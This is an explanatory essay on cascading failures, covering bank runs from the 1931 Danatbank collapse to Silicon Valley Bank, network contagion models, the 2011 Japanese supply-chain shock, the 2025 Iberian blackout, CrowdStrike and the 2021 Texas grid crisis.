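Germany was already in the Great Depression in May 1931, when Creditanstalt, Austria's largest bank, failed. The failure made investors nervous about German banks, which had little capital and relied heavily on short-term deposits from abroad. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) describes how foreigners withdrew their money over the following weeks and deposits between banks also shrank.

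In the same month, Danatbank learned of huge losses at Nordwolle, a textile firm whose managers had speculated badly and hidden the results in a Dutch shell company. Nordwolle went bankrupt in June. It owed Danatbank the equivalent of 80% of the bank's equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. When the scale of the problem became public in July, ordinary customers rushed to withdraw their savings. Danatbank failed, and so did Dresdner Bank, which was almost as large and had also lent heavily to Nordwolle. Fifteen small banks also failed, along with a Leipzig bank about a sixth of Danatbank's size. The government declared a three-week bank holiday and in effect took Germany off the gold standard.

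A central bank can normally stop a run by lending to the bank in trouble. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, had promised to exchange marks for gold at a fixed rate, and by law it had to hold gold and foreign currency worth 40% of the notes it issued. Its reserves were already running out, and any marks it created for Danatbank would have gone to people trying to exchange them for gold or dollars. The Reichsbank therefore needed a large foreign loan, and France was the obvious lender. But the French and German governments were quarrelling over First World War reparations and Germany's proposed customs union with Austria, and the Reichsbank did not get a large enough loan.

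Historians still disagree about whether this was mainly a banking crisis. Some blame banks that had lent recklessly in the 1920s. Others, including Thomas Ferguson and Peter Temin, blame the German government, whose attempt to renegotiate reparations frightened foreign lenders. If the second group is right, much of the apparent contagion between banks was a common shock, because people who distrusted the mark had a reason to withdraw their money from every German bank at once.

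Blickle, Brunnermeier and Luck (2022) found in *Who Can Tell Which Banks Will Fail?* that deposits fell by about 20% during the run. Households and ordinary firms withdrew as much from banks that survived as from banks that failed, but deposits from other banks fell almost only at the banks that failed. Bankers apparently knew which of their competitors were in trouble, while the public did not. According to the published version of the paper, this knowledge kept banks lending to one another even in the crisis.

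Most of the money came out of time deposits, which customers had agreed to leave in place for a while. Liberty Street Economics (2022), the research blog of the New York Fed, adds that many customers who stayed moved their savings into accounts they could empty on demand, in case they had to leave quickly. The equal withdrawals from good and bad banks could have come from frightened customers who couldn't tell the banks apart, or from customers who had lost faith in the currency.

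### How a sound bank can fail

The standard model of a bank run dates from 1983 and appeared again in Diamond and Dybvig (2000), *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, explained it with a numerical example. A hundred people each put $1 into a bank, which lends the money out. Each dollar lent returns $2 if the bank waits until the loans fall due, but only $1 if it calls them in early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits.

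If only those 25 withdraw, the bank calls in $32 of loans to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, which is $1.81 for each of the 75 who waited. The bank has kept its promises, and the unlucky 25 have more than the $1 they would have had from making the loans themselves. The deposit works as insurance against needing cash at a bad time. The average payout is $1.68, compared with $1.75 from holding the loans directly, but cautious people will accept that.

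The weakness is that each early withdrawal uses up $1.28 of loans that would later have been worth $2.56. If a share *f* of depositors withdraws early, each person who waits gets

2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*).

When half withdraw, those who wait get $1.44 each, still more than the $1.28 on offer now. When 60% withdraw, they get only $1.16. Once 79 people ask for their money, the bank can't pay them all and nothing is left for the rest. Waiting and withdrawing pay the same when 56.25% withdraw, so a depositor who expects fewer withdrawals than that should wait, and one who expects more should hurry to the bank. If everyone expects 25 withdrawals, there will be 25, but if everyone expects a run, there will be 100, even though the bank's loans are equally good in both cases.

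In Granovetter's terms, 25 depositors have a threshold of zero and the other 75 have a threshold of 56.25%. Because those 75 thresholds are identical, the run starts only when some event convinces nearly everybody that nearly everybody else will withdraw, whereas his riot builds up one person at a time. A newspaper story can do this even if many readers know it is false, since they may expect others to believe it.

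Diamond also uses the example to compare ways of stopping a run. If the bank announces that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask, the other 75 can be sure of their $1.81 and have no reason to run, so the bank never has to turn anyone away. This works only if depositors believe the announcement and the bank knows how many of them need cash. If the bank guesses too low, some people can't get money they need. Deposit insurance avoids that problem because the government promises to pay everybody and can raise taxes to do so. Lending by the central bank can also work if depositors trust that it will happen.

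In July 1931 Danatbank's depositors had no insurance, and the Reichsbank could not promise unlimited loans. The bank holiday suspended withdrawals only after the run had begun, which was too late to deter it.

Danatbank fits the model poorly, since its loans were not sound and Nordwolle had cost it most of its equity. The model better describes the banks that survived, where ordinary customers withdrew deposits just as heavily.

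### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

Banks also lend to one another, so when one fails, the banks that lent to it lose money. Economists had long disagreed about whether many such loans make a banking system safer, because each bank bears a smaller share of any loss, or more dangerous, because the loss can reach more banks. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that such loans can do either, depending on the size of the loss.

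Their model has *n* banks of equal size. Each earns *a* in normal times and must first pay *v* to depositors, employees and the tax office, which leaves *a* − *v* to spare. Each also owes a total of *y* to other banks, which owe it the same amount. Then one bank suffers a loss. The critical size of that loss is

ε* = *n*(*a* − *v*),

or the spare money of all the banks put together. The result requires the debts between banks to be large enough for trouble to spread, with *y* greater than (*n* − 1)(*a* − *v*). In the basic version, a bank in trouble also gets nothing for its long-term investments if it sells them early.

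Suppose ten banks each earn 12, owe 11 to depositors and other outside creditors, owe 10 to other banks and are owed 10 by other banks. Each has 1 to spare, so the critical loss is 10. Suppose first that the banks form a ring, in which each owes its whole 10 to the next, and that one bank loses 4.5. It earns 7.5 and collects 10 from the bank behind it, for a total of 17.5. After paying its outside creditors 11, it has 6.5 for the next bank, 3.5 less than it owes. The second bank uses its spare 1 and ends up 2.5 short, the third is 1.5 short and the fourth is 0.5 short. The fifth can cover the remaining 0.5, so four banks fail to pay their debts in full.

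If every bank instead owes an equal amount to each of the other nine, the same shortfall of 3.5 costs each creditor 0.39. They can all afford that, so only the first bank fails.

If the loss is 10.5, the stricken bank in the fully linked network can't pay its depositors in full, so the other banks get nothing from it. Each of them loses 1.11, slightly more than the 1 it has to spare, so each also pays the others too little, and all ten fail. All ten also fail in the ring. The table gives the number of failures for three sizes of loss and adds a third arrangement, in which the banks form two groups of five with full links inside each group and none between them.

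| Loss at one bank | Ring of ten | Ten fully linked banks | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 10.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

When the loss rises from 9.5 to 10.5, the fully linked network goes from the best arrangement to one of the two worst. The separate groups do better against the larger loss because half the banks have no link to the bank that suffers it. But this separation leaves that bank's depositors with a loss of 5.5, compared with 0.5 in the fully linked network. As in Watts's networks, a long series of harmless failures is therefore weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

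If several banks suffer losses at the same time, the critical loss for each is ε* divided by their number. This applies to Germany, where Nordwolle's bankruptcy hit Danatbank and Dresdner Bank together. Because Dresdner Bank had its own losses on Nordwolle, its failure is weak evidence of contagion through loans between banks. Acemoglu and colleagues note that trouble can also spread through the withdrawal of short-term funding and through forced sales that lower the price of assets other banks hold, and that their model leaves out both. In 1931 the withdrawal of funding caused much of the damage, so the model is more useful for understanding how such systems can fail than for explaining this particular failure.

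### Danatbank's cities and the Nazi vote

The Nazi party won 18.3% of the vote in September 1930 and 37.4% in July 1932, at the first parliamentary election after the banks failed. Over 80% of the fall in Germany's durable goods output came after the banking crisis began. But many other things changed in those two years, so we can't tell from national figures how much the bank failures contributed. Doerr and colleagues therefore compared cities that had depended on Danatbank with cities that had not.

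No usable records of individual loans survive, so the researchers looked up which banks paid out dividends for each of Germany's 5,610 joint-stock companies in 1929. They used this because a firm usually had a long relationship with one main bank. They counted a city as exposed if Danatbank had a branch there or if the bank's client firms held an above-average share of local company assets. By this measure, 46% of the 209 cities in the study were exposed.

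Between 1928 and 1934 incomes fell by 14.4% in the average city. They fell by 7.8 percentage points more in exposed cities than in the others, after allowing for differences between provinces. Among 386 firms with payroll figures for both 1929 and 1934, Danatbank's clients cut their wage bills by 21 to 27 points more than other firms did. Only 27 of these firms were clients, but the gap was about as large when the researchers compared firms in the same industry and city.

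The Nazi share of the vote rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city between the two elections, and by 2.9 points more in exposed cities than in the others. With the margin of error, that difference could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 4.5 points. It was still 2.9 points at the next two elections.

Before Danatbank failed, the cities exposed to it do not appear to have been in more trouble than others or more inclined towards the Nazis. They were larger, which the estimates allow for, but their support for the Nazis had grown no faster at earlier elections. Their unemployment had also risen no faster before the summer of 1931, but it rose by 5 points more in the year after. Danatbank's clients had no more debt than those of the other big banks. The results also hold for clients and branches that dated from before the bank's expansion in the 1920s, when it might have taken on riskier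 customers.

The effect was much larger in cities with a history of antisemitism. Where antisemitic parties had won votes before the First World War, exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi gain, compared with 1.9 points elsewhere. In cities with a history of pogroms it added 5.1 points, compared with 1.8 in those without. Each of the more antisemitic groups contained fewer than 50 cities, so the exact figures are uncertain. Among cities not exposed to Danatbank, those with a history of antisemitism did not reliably swing further to the Nazis, although Nazi support there was generally higher to begin with.

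In cities where Dresdner Bank had a presence, incomes fell by an extra 7 points, almost exactly as much as in Danatbank's cities, but the Nazi vote rose no faster than elsewhere. Doerr and colleagues attribute the difference to whom the public blamed. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers accused him by name of causing the crisis and profiting from it. Mentions of him in the German-language press rose about fiftyfold, while mentions of Dresdner Bank's managers hardly changed, although several of them were also Jewish.

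Two banks are a very small sample, and Danatbank's failure was also the more conspicuous one. But that alone would not explain why the extra Nazi votes came disproportionately from cities with a history of antisemitism. The researchers also estimate that lost income explains at most about a tenth of Danatbank's effect on the vote. The failure seems to have won the Nazis votes mostly because it gave them an antisemitic story that some voters were ready to believe.

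Exposed cities later scored higher on an index of persecution that combines attacks on synagogues in 1938, deportations of Jews, and letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation (the typical spread between cities), and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for the votes.

The estimated effect of Danatbank's failure is too small to show that it brought Hitler to power. Since 46% of cities were exposed, an extra 2.9 percentage points in each adds only about 1.3 points to the average city's Nazi vote, which rose by 17 points. If the same held for the whole country, the party would have won about 36% in July 1932 without the bank's failure, still far ahead of the Social Democrats, who got less than 22%.

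The true national effect could be much larger, because the bank holiday, the shortage of credit and the propaganda reached every city, and a comparison between cities cancels out the effects they shared. It could also be smaller, for example if firms in other cities picked up business that Danatbank's clients lost. Doerr and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the countrywide effect. They do cite the Nazi party's own newspaper, which in 1932 called the summer of 1931 a turning point in its support among the middle class, but a party newspaper is not a reliable guide to why people voted for the party. Their subtitle, *How Failing Banks Paved Hitler's Path to Power*, claims more than the city figures can support.

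The bank failures of 1931 also came too late to explain the Nazi party's first breakthrough, when its share of the vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930. Votes alone did not make Hitler chancellor. The party's share had slipped to 33.1% by November 1932, but President Hindenburg appointed him two months later.

### Was it austerity instead?

Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, tried to balance the budget by emergency decree. He cut benefits and public salaries and raised taxes, partly because he hoped that visible suffering would persuade other countries to end reparations. Between 1930 and 1932, spending fell in real terms by 8% at the state level and 14% at the national level. Hitler published a pamphlet against the last decree and predicted that the decree would help his party win.

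*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) uses data from about a hundred cities and a thousand districts at the four elections from 1930 to 1933. When a city's spending fell by one standard deviation, the Nazi share of its vote rose by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Cuts to health, welfare and housing had the clearest effect. In the larger cities, Nazi support also grew more where death rates rose. Accounting for death rates weakened the link between health spending and the Nazi vote by about a third, which suggests that austerity increased Nazi support partly by causing real hardship. The Nazis appear to have gained mostly at the expense of the Centre Party, to which Brüning belonged.

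A collapsing local economy might have led a city to cut its spending and its residents to vote for the Nazis, without the cuts causing the votes. To address this, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used the share of each city's budget that had come from the national government in 1929. Brüning's cuts were bound to hurt cities that depended more on this money, whatever the state of their local economies. This method gave a slightly larger but less precise estimate of the cuts' effect on the Nazi vote.

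One advantage of austerity as an explanation is that it began before the Nazi breakthrough of September 1930. But the first decree came only two months before that election, so voters were probably reacting more to the policy than to its effects.

After July 1931 the two explanations are harder to separate. Doerr and colleagues compare cities within the same state or province, which they argue removes the influence of austerity because the states carried it out. But according to Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, the states made only 22% of the cuts and local authorities made about 40%, so the cuts could differ greatly between two cities in the same province. Local spending cuts may therefore explain some of the 2.9 points attributed to Danatbank. The bank's failure may also have caused some of those cuts, since a city whose residents lose income also loses tax revenue.

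This overlap seems limited, because cities tied to Dresdner Bank lost as much income as those tied to Danatbank and presumably came under similar pressure to cut spending, but did not show the same extra swing to the Nazis. On this evidence, austerity better explains the nationwide rise in Nazi support, and Danatbank's failure helps explain why support rose more in some cities than in others.

### 2008: a rescue on a large scale

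On 15 September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt with more than $600 billion in debts. A day later a large money market fund, a type of fund savers treat much like a bank account, announced that losses on Lehman's debt had pushed its shares below their usual value of a dollar. Investors took about $300 billion out of similar funds within a week. Customers of Washington Mutual, a savings bank, withdrew $16.7 billion, about 9% of its deposits, in ten days, and regulators closed it.

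The American authorities then did most of what the Reichsbank had been unable to do. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, and the Treasury guaranteed money market funds by the end of the week. In October Congress approved up to $700 billion to support the financial system and raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 per customer at each bank. The Treasury put $125 billion of new capital into nine large banks. The Federal Reserve also lent dollars to other central banks, and by December these loans had reached about $580 billion. It could create as many dollars as it needed because the dollar was no longer tied to gold.

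The American recession was still severe, with output falling by about 4% and unemployment reaching 10%. In Germany after 1929, industrial output fell by 40% and a third of the workforce lost their jobs. American government support kept losses at a few firms from bringing down most of the others, but it accounts for only part of the difference, since Germany was already in a depression when its banks failed and its government was cutting spending. The support did not prevent a political reaction, and many voters resented the rescue itself.

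### Silicon Valley Bank: a run in two days

In 1931 the whole German banking system lost about 20% of its deposits in a run that lasted weeks. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, collapsed much faster. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise capital. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. They were set to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, when regulators closed the bank.

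As at Danatbank, depositors had reason to be afraid. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bank's bonds by about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity. Its customers were also unusually likely to run. About 94% of deposits by value were above the insurance limit, and many of the start-ups that banked there shared the same investors, who told them to withdraw their money. Diamond had pointed out in 2007 that a bank is safer when its depositors do not all get their news from the same source. These customers could also move millions of dollars from a phone.

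The trouble spread the same Friday, when customers of Signature Bank in New York withdrew about a fifth of its deposits within hours. By Sunday evening the authorities had closed Signature too and guaranteed every deposit at both banks, however large, but they did not protect shareholders. The Federal Reserve offered other banks loans of up to a year against government bonds and similar securities, which it valued at face value so that banks would not have to sell them at a loss. A third bank, First Republic, lost about $100 billion in deposits in the first quarter and failed on 1 May, but there was no general run.

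In Diamond's example, a depositor runs because the payout from waiting depends on how many others withdraw. A full guarantee removes that dependence, and with it the reason to join a run. After the run on Silicon Valley Bank, the American authorities had a weekend to arrange such a guarantee. If the run had begun on a Monday, they would have had to arrange it overnight, while customers of other banks could already see what was happening.

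## Japan in 2011 and Spain and Portugal in 2025: cascades that stopped

A bank run spreads through what depositors expect of one another, but factories and power stations can also fail in a chain because of missing parts or unstable voltage, whatever anyone expects. In March 2011 an earthquake damaged a small part of the Japanese economy and cut the sales of firms hundreds of kilometres away. In April 2025 Spain lost a few power plants, and a blackout across Spain and Portugal followed within half a minute. Both cascades did a lot of damage but stopped well short of a social breakdown.

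### Japan: shortages passed from firm to firm

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami and the failure of the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. More than 19,000 people died. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points in the following fiscal year. That alone would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 percentage points, but national growth fell by about 0.4 points.

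In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) examined whether links between firms accounted for the missing part. They followed about 750,000 firms, some 21,000 of them headquartered in the disaster area, using the files of a credit-reporting agency that asks firms to name their suppliers and customers. For every other firm, they counted the supply links between it and that area. They left out all firms based in the four prefectures, since damaged roads could have hurt those directly, and compared the rest with firms in the same industry and prefecture that were at least five links away.

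| Links from the disaster area | Change in sales growth, customers' side (points) | Change in sales growth, suppliers' side (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| 2 | −2.8 | −2.1 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| 4 | −2.1 | −1.0 |

The power shortage that followed the disaster hit many firms at once, but it can't fully explain these losses, because they also appeared in western Japan, which had no real shortage. The government told large electricity users in the east to cut their consumption by 15% that summer. The west was spared because it runs on 60-hertz current and the east on 50, and very little power can cross between them. Yet direct customers of stricken firms in the west lost 4.3 percentage points of growth, and direct suppliers lost 3.0. When the researchers rewired the supply links at random, keeping each firm's number of customers the same, the effect disappeared.

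The data give only the address of each firm's headquarters, which is their main weakness. A company based in Osaka may have had a factory on the flooded coast. Among firms with a single plant, direct customers and direct suppliers each lost 2.3 points of growth, so damaged branch factories may explain some of the larger figures. The sample also includes only firms that reported sales in all three years, which probably helps explain why firms inside the disaster area appear to have lost only 3.3 points, about as much as their customers elsewhere.

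A loss of two or three percentage points is small for one firm, whose sales usually vary much more from year to year. These losses added up because so many firms were within a few links of the coast. Using a model of the whole economy, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points, and that it would have reduced it by 0.21 if firms in the disaster area had traded only with one another. They had to assume how much of the area's capital the disaster destroyed, and used 32.5%, the middle of a range from 22% to 43%. The ratio of the two estimates corresponds to a loop gain of a little over one-half.

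### Parts that nobody else makes

How far a shortage spreads depends on how easily buyers can replace the missing goods. Suppose an input makes up 1% of a factory's costs, and the factory loses a fifth of its supply of that input. If each unit of its product requires a fixed amount of the input, its output falls by a fifth. If it can replace the input about as easily as the standard economics textbook case assumes, its output falls by roughly 0.2%.

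Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for the rigid factory and one for the textbook case. Carvalho and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 1.2 between inputs from different suppliers over a year, which gives a buyer time to look for alternatives. They cite a study by Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar of the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which estimated it at between 0.2 and 0.6 over a few months. The elasticity between purchased inputs as a whole and a firm's own labour and machinery is low even over a year, at about 0.6 by Carvalho and colleagues' estimate, because workers and machines can do little without parts.

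After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, car makers coped more easily with a shortage of paint pigment than with a shortage of chips. A single German-owned plant in Fukushima made the glittering pigment, and when it closed, some car makers stopped taking orders for certain shades of black and red but went on selling cars in other colours. The earthquake also closed a factory of the chip maker Renesas, whose microcontrollers control engines and brakes. Car makers design each model around a particular chip, so they couldn't simply buy another one, and assembly lines in several countries slowed or stopped.

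When a missing part stops an assembly line, the manufacturer also stops buying other parts, such as tyres and seats. Carvalho and colleagues summarise work by Barrot and Sauvagnat on American natural disasters, which found that a supplier's failure hurts the customer's other suppliers only if the failed supplier made something specialised. The loss of a hard-to-replace part therefore spreads the shock forward to the customer and then back to its other suppliers, including those the disaster did not directly affect.

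The Japanese cascade faded within about a year. National industrial production was down 13.4% in April 2011 and had returned to its earlier growth rate by the following spring. Roads, railways and ports were mostly working again by the end of March. An early version of the study by Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading links, which partly repaired the network. More than nine-tenths of the economy had no direct damage and could supply the rest. An earthquake in the Tokai region, the centre of Japanese manufacturing, would be harder to absorb. In the same model, it would cut growth by between 0.5 and 2.2 percentage points, depending on how wide an area it struck.

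### Spain and Portugal: 27 seconds

Shortages took months to pass through Japanese industry, but the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within 27 seconds on 28 April 2025, between 12:32:57 and 12:33:24 Spanish time. About 60 million people lost power, according to a report from the German university FAU (2025). *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first there caused by excessive voltage.

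High-voltage lines and the equipment connected to them pass some energy back and forth without delivering it to anyone. Engineers call this reactive power. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus of it, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb the surplus.

Shortly after noon, power flows in the European grid began to swing. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain. These steps left each line carrying less power, which raised the voltage, and operators had few ways to lower it again. Absorbing reactive power lowers voltage, but Spain's solar and wind farms absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, however high the voltage went, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Shunt reactors also absorb reactive power, but operators switched them by hand and had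 disconnected some during the swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Spain also allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and this higher limit left little room below the level at which plants disconnect.

Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the sequence of events from the investigators' earlier factual report, timed to fractions of a second. The sizes of the three losses in the table come from the final report.

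| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco opens |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
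| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system is dead |

The three losses came to about 2,000 MW. Spain had been using 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, so the plants that set off the collapse had supplied less than a tenth of the two countries' demand. Klaus Kaschnitz, who helped lead the investigation, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

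Protection devices spread the failure. Each one disconnects its plant when the voltage gets too high, because high voltage can destroy equipment. But a disconnected plant also stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for all the others. The process is closer to Granovetter's riot than to a chain of neighbours, since every plant responds to conditions on the same grid and many had thresholds just above the normal operating range. Some thresholds were too low, and ENTSO-E found that many protection settings did not match the rules or the needs of the system. The Granada transformer disconnected after a device on its lower-voltage side reacted, although the voltage on the main grid beside it was 417.9 kilovolts, well inside the limit. When investigators published the sequence in October 2025, they still had no definite cause for most of the later disconnections.

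Spain and Portugal did have an automatic safeguard, but it suited a shortage of power rather than the excess voltage they faced. When a grid has too little power, its frequency falls, and devices cut off blocks of customers to restore the balance. The devices did this at 12:33:19. Customers also help hold voltage down by loading the lines and absorbing reactive power, so cutting them off doesn't fix excess voltage and tends to make it worse.

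### The border and the restart

In Spain and Portugal, the cascade continued until there was nothing left to disconnect. Automatic devices had spread the failure from plant to plant, but the same sort of device stopped it at the Pyrenees. Relays on the lines to France detected that the grids on either side were out of step and disconnected them. France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear reactor shut down, but the rest of Europe had no noticeable disruption.

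Spain has few power lines to France for its size. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) suggests that adding links between grids makes them safer only up to a point. In its simulations, adding a moderate number of links between two grids cut one grid's risk of a large cascade by about 70%, because the neighbour could take some of the extra load. With too many links, more cascades spread into each grid from its neighbour.

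The links to France and Morocco also shortened the blackout. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so restoring normal voltage was not enough to bring the grid back, a form of hysteresis that lasted hours. Power was flowing in from France by 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and from Morocco by 13:04 (ENTSO-E, 2025). Meanwhile, hydroelectric plants that can start unaided began to power small separate areas, which operators then joined together. Portugal could import power only from Spain. Its own two self-starting plants failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain came back at 18:36. Operators finished restoring the Portuguese grid by 00:22 and the Spanish one by about 04:00. By 07:00, Spain's grid operator had restored 99.95% of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

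*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* cites eight reported deaths. It also estimates that 167 more people than expected died in Spain over the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and finds no clear excess in Portugal. Another estimate, of 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, has a range that includes zero. According to heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, an elderly couple and their son in Galicia died, apparently from the fumes of a petrol generator they had started to keep a ventilator running.

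The blackout lasted less than a day, in mild spring weather, and hospitals had generators. Backup supplies are buffers that last for a fixed time, often a few hours for a mobile phone mast and a few days for a hospital with fuel in its tank. Most of the important backups outlasted the blackout. People's behaviour also had almost no effect on the failure, unlike in a bank run.

### Two networks that depend on each other

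A phone mast needs electricity, and the people restarting a grid need phones. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents the best-known model of two networks that depend on each other. The networks are of equal size, for example power stations and the computers that control them, and the links within each network are random. The model pairs each station with one computer at random. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network.

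Now remove some stations at random. Their computers fail with them, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. The stations that relied on those computers fail in turn, and the damage goes back and forth until it dies out or nothing is left. If *p* is the share of nodes that survive the initial removal, *k* the average number of links per node and *S* the share still working at the end, a single network settles where

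*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*)),

and a dependent pair where

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))².

The part in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. In the pair, a node needs such a link in both networks, hence the square. With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, dependent pair |
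|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks steadily and disappears only when three-quarters of its nodes are gone, whereas the pair drops from 37% to nothing between one row and the next. Well-connected hubs make a single network robust, but they don't help here because a hub may depend on a partner with hardly any links. The remedy is to reduce the dependence, for example by giving the computers emergency power. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) report in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* that the collapse is abrupt when 80% of nodes depend on a partner and gradual when only 10% do.

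The usual illustration is the Italian blackout of September 2003, with maps of stations and servers failing in turn. Those maps show a simulation of the model on Italian geography, with each server assigned to the nearest station, rather than the actual sequence of failures. The blackout began when a power line in Switzerland flashed over to a tree and other lines overloaded.

Engineers object to the model because when a line fails, its current moves to every parallel path at once instead of spreading like an infection, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of kilometres away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern American grid. Damage to the pattern of connections was only a rough guide to the size of the blackout (correlation 0.48),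 and many disturbances that barely affected the connections caused very large blackouts.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) reversed the main result in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. They attached a communication network to a model of the Polish grid, knocked out 5% of nodes at random, and let the control centre use whatever connections remained to relieve overloaded lines. The more stations they connected, the better the grid survived, even when local power cuts could disable the communications. More connections did harm only when a station shut down the moment it lost contact, a design that engineers take care to avoid.

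The Iberian blackout gives Korkali and colleagues some support, because loss of communications did not cause it and faster automatic control of the reactors might have prevented it. But their power-flow model, like that of Hines and colleagues, makes the standard simplification of ignoring changes in voltage, so it could not have produced this blackout either. The model of Buldyrev and colleagues is better evidence that dependence can turn gradual failure into sudden failure than that real grids are close to failing this way.

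### CrowdStrike: the same fault in millions of computers

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The update required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have, and the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

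The CrowdStrike outage was mostly a common shock, though it looked like a cascade. Crashed computers did not cause others to crash. A machine failed if it ran Falcon on Windows and received the update during the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. Some later damage did pass from one system to another. Delta Air Lines lost track of its crews and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most other airlines recovered much sooner.

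Spare capacity and backup power would not have prevented the crashes, because spare machines running the same software received the same fault. Variety in software helped limit the damage. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, and Macs were unaffected. Sending the update to a small group of machines first would have been a simple way to limit the damage further, and CrowdStrike now does this. The risk grows as more firms use the same supplier of security software or AI models.

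### Texas: four and a half minutes

In February 2021, a common shock nearly started a cascade in Texas, whose grid has only weak links to the rest of the country. Severe cold froze power plants and gas wells across the state. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards (NERC), found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days. That was nearly half the highest winter demand the grid had ever met.

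Early on 15 February the frequency of the Texas grid, normally 60 hertz, fell below 59.4. After nine minutes at that level, generators could have begun to disconnect to protect themselves, and each disconnection would have lowered the frequency further. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off more and more customers, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. This is why Texas is often said to have been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a total blackout. But that figure is the time left before generators could have begun to disconnect, not a measure of how likely a collapse was. The lowest frequency was 59.302 hertz, and at 59.3 automatic devices would have cut off further customers. Unlike in Spain, this was the right response to the problem, and it might have prevented a collapse.

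Texas's gas and electricity networks also depended on each other. Gas plants supplied much of the electricity, and some gas wells and compressors ran on electricity. When utilities cut power to customers, they also cut it to some of these wells and compressors, which left power plants with less fuel. The size of this feedback is uncertain. In ERCOT's own figures, reported in T&D World's *ERCOT files preliminary report with Texas regulators on February extreme weather event*, weather accounted for 54% of the missing capacity at the worst moment and fuel problems for 12%. Federal investigators, who counted outages over a wider area and a longer time, put the share due to fuel at nearly a third. Part of the fuel shortage came from frozen wells, so the feedback must have accounted for less than either fuel figure.

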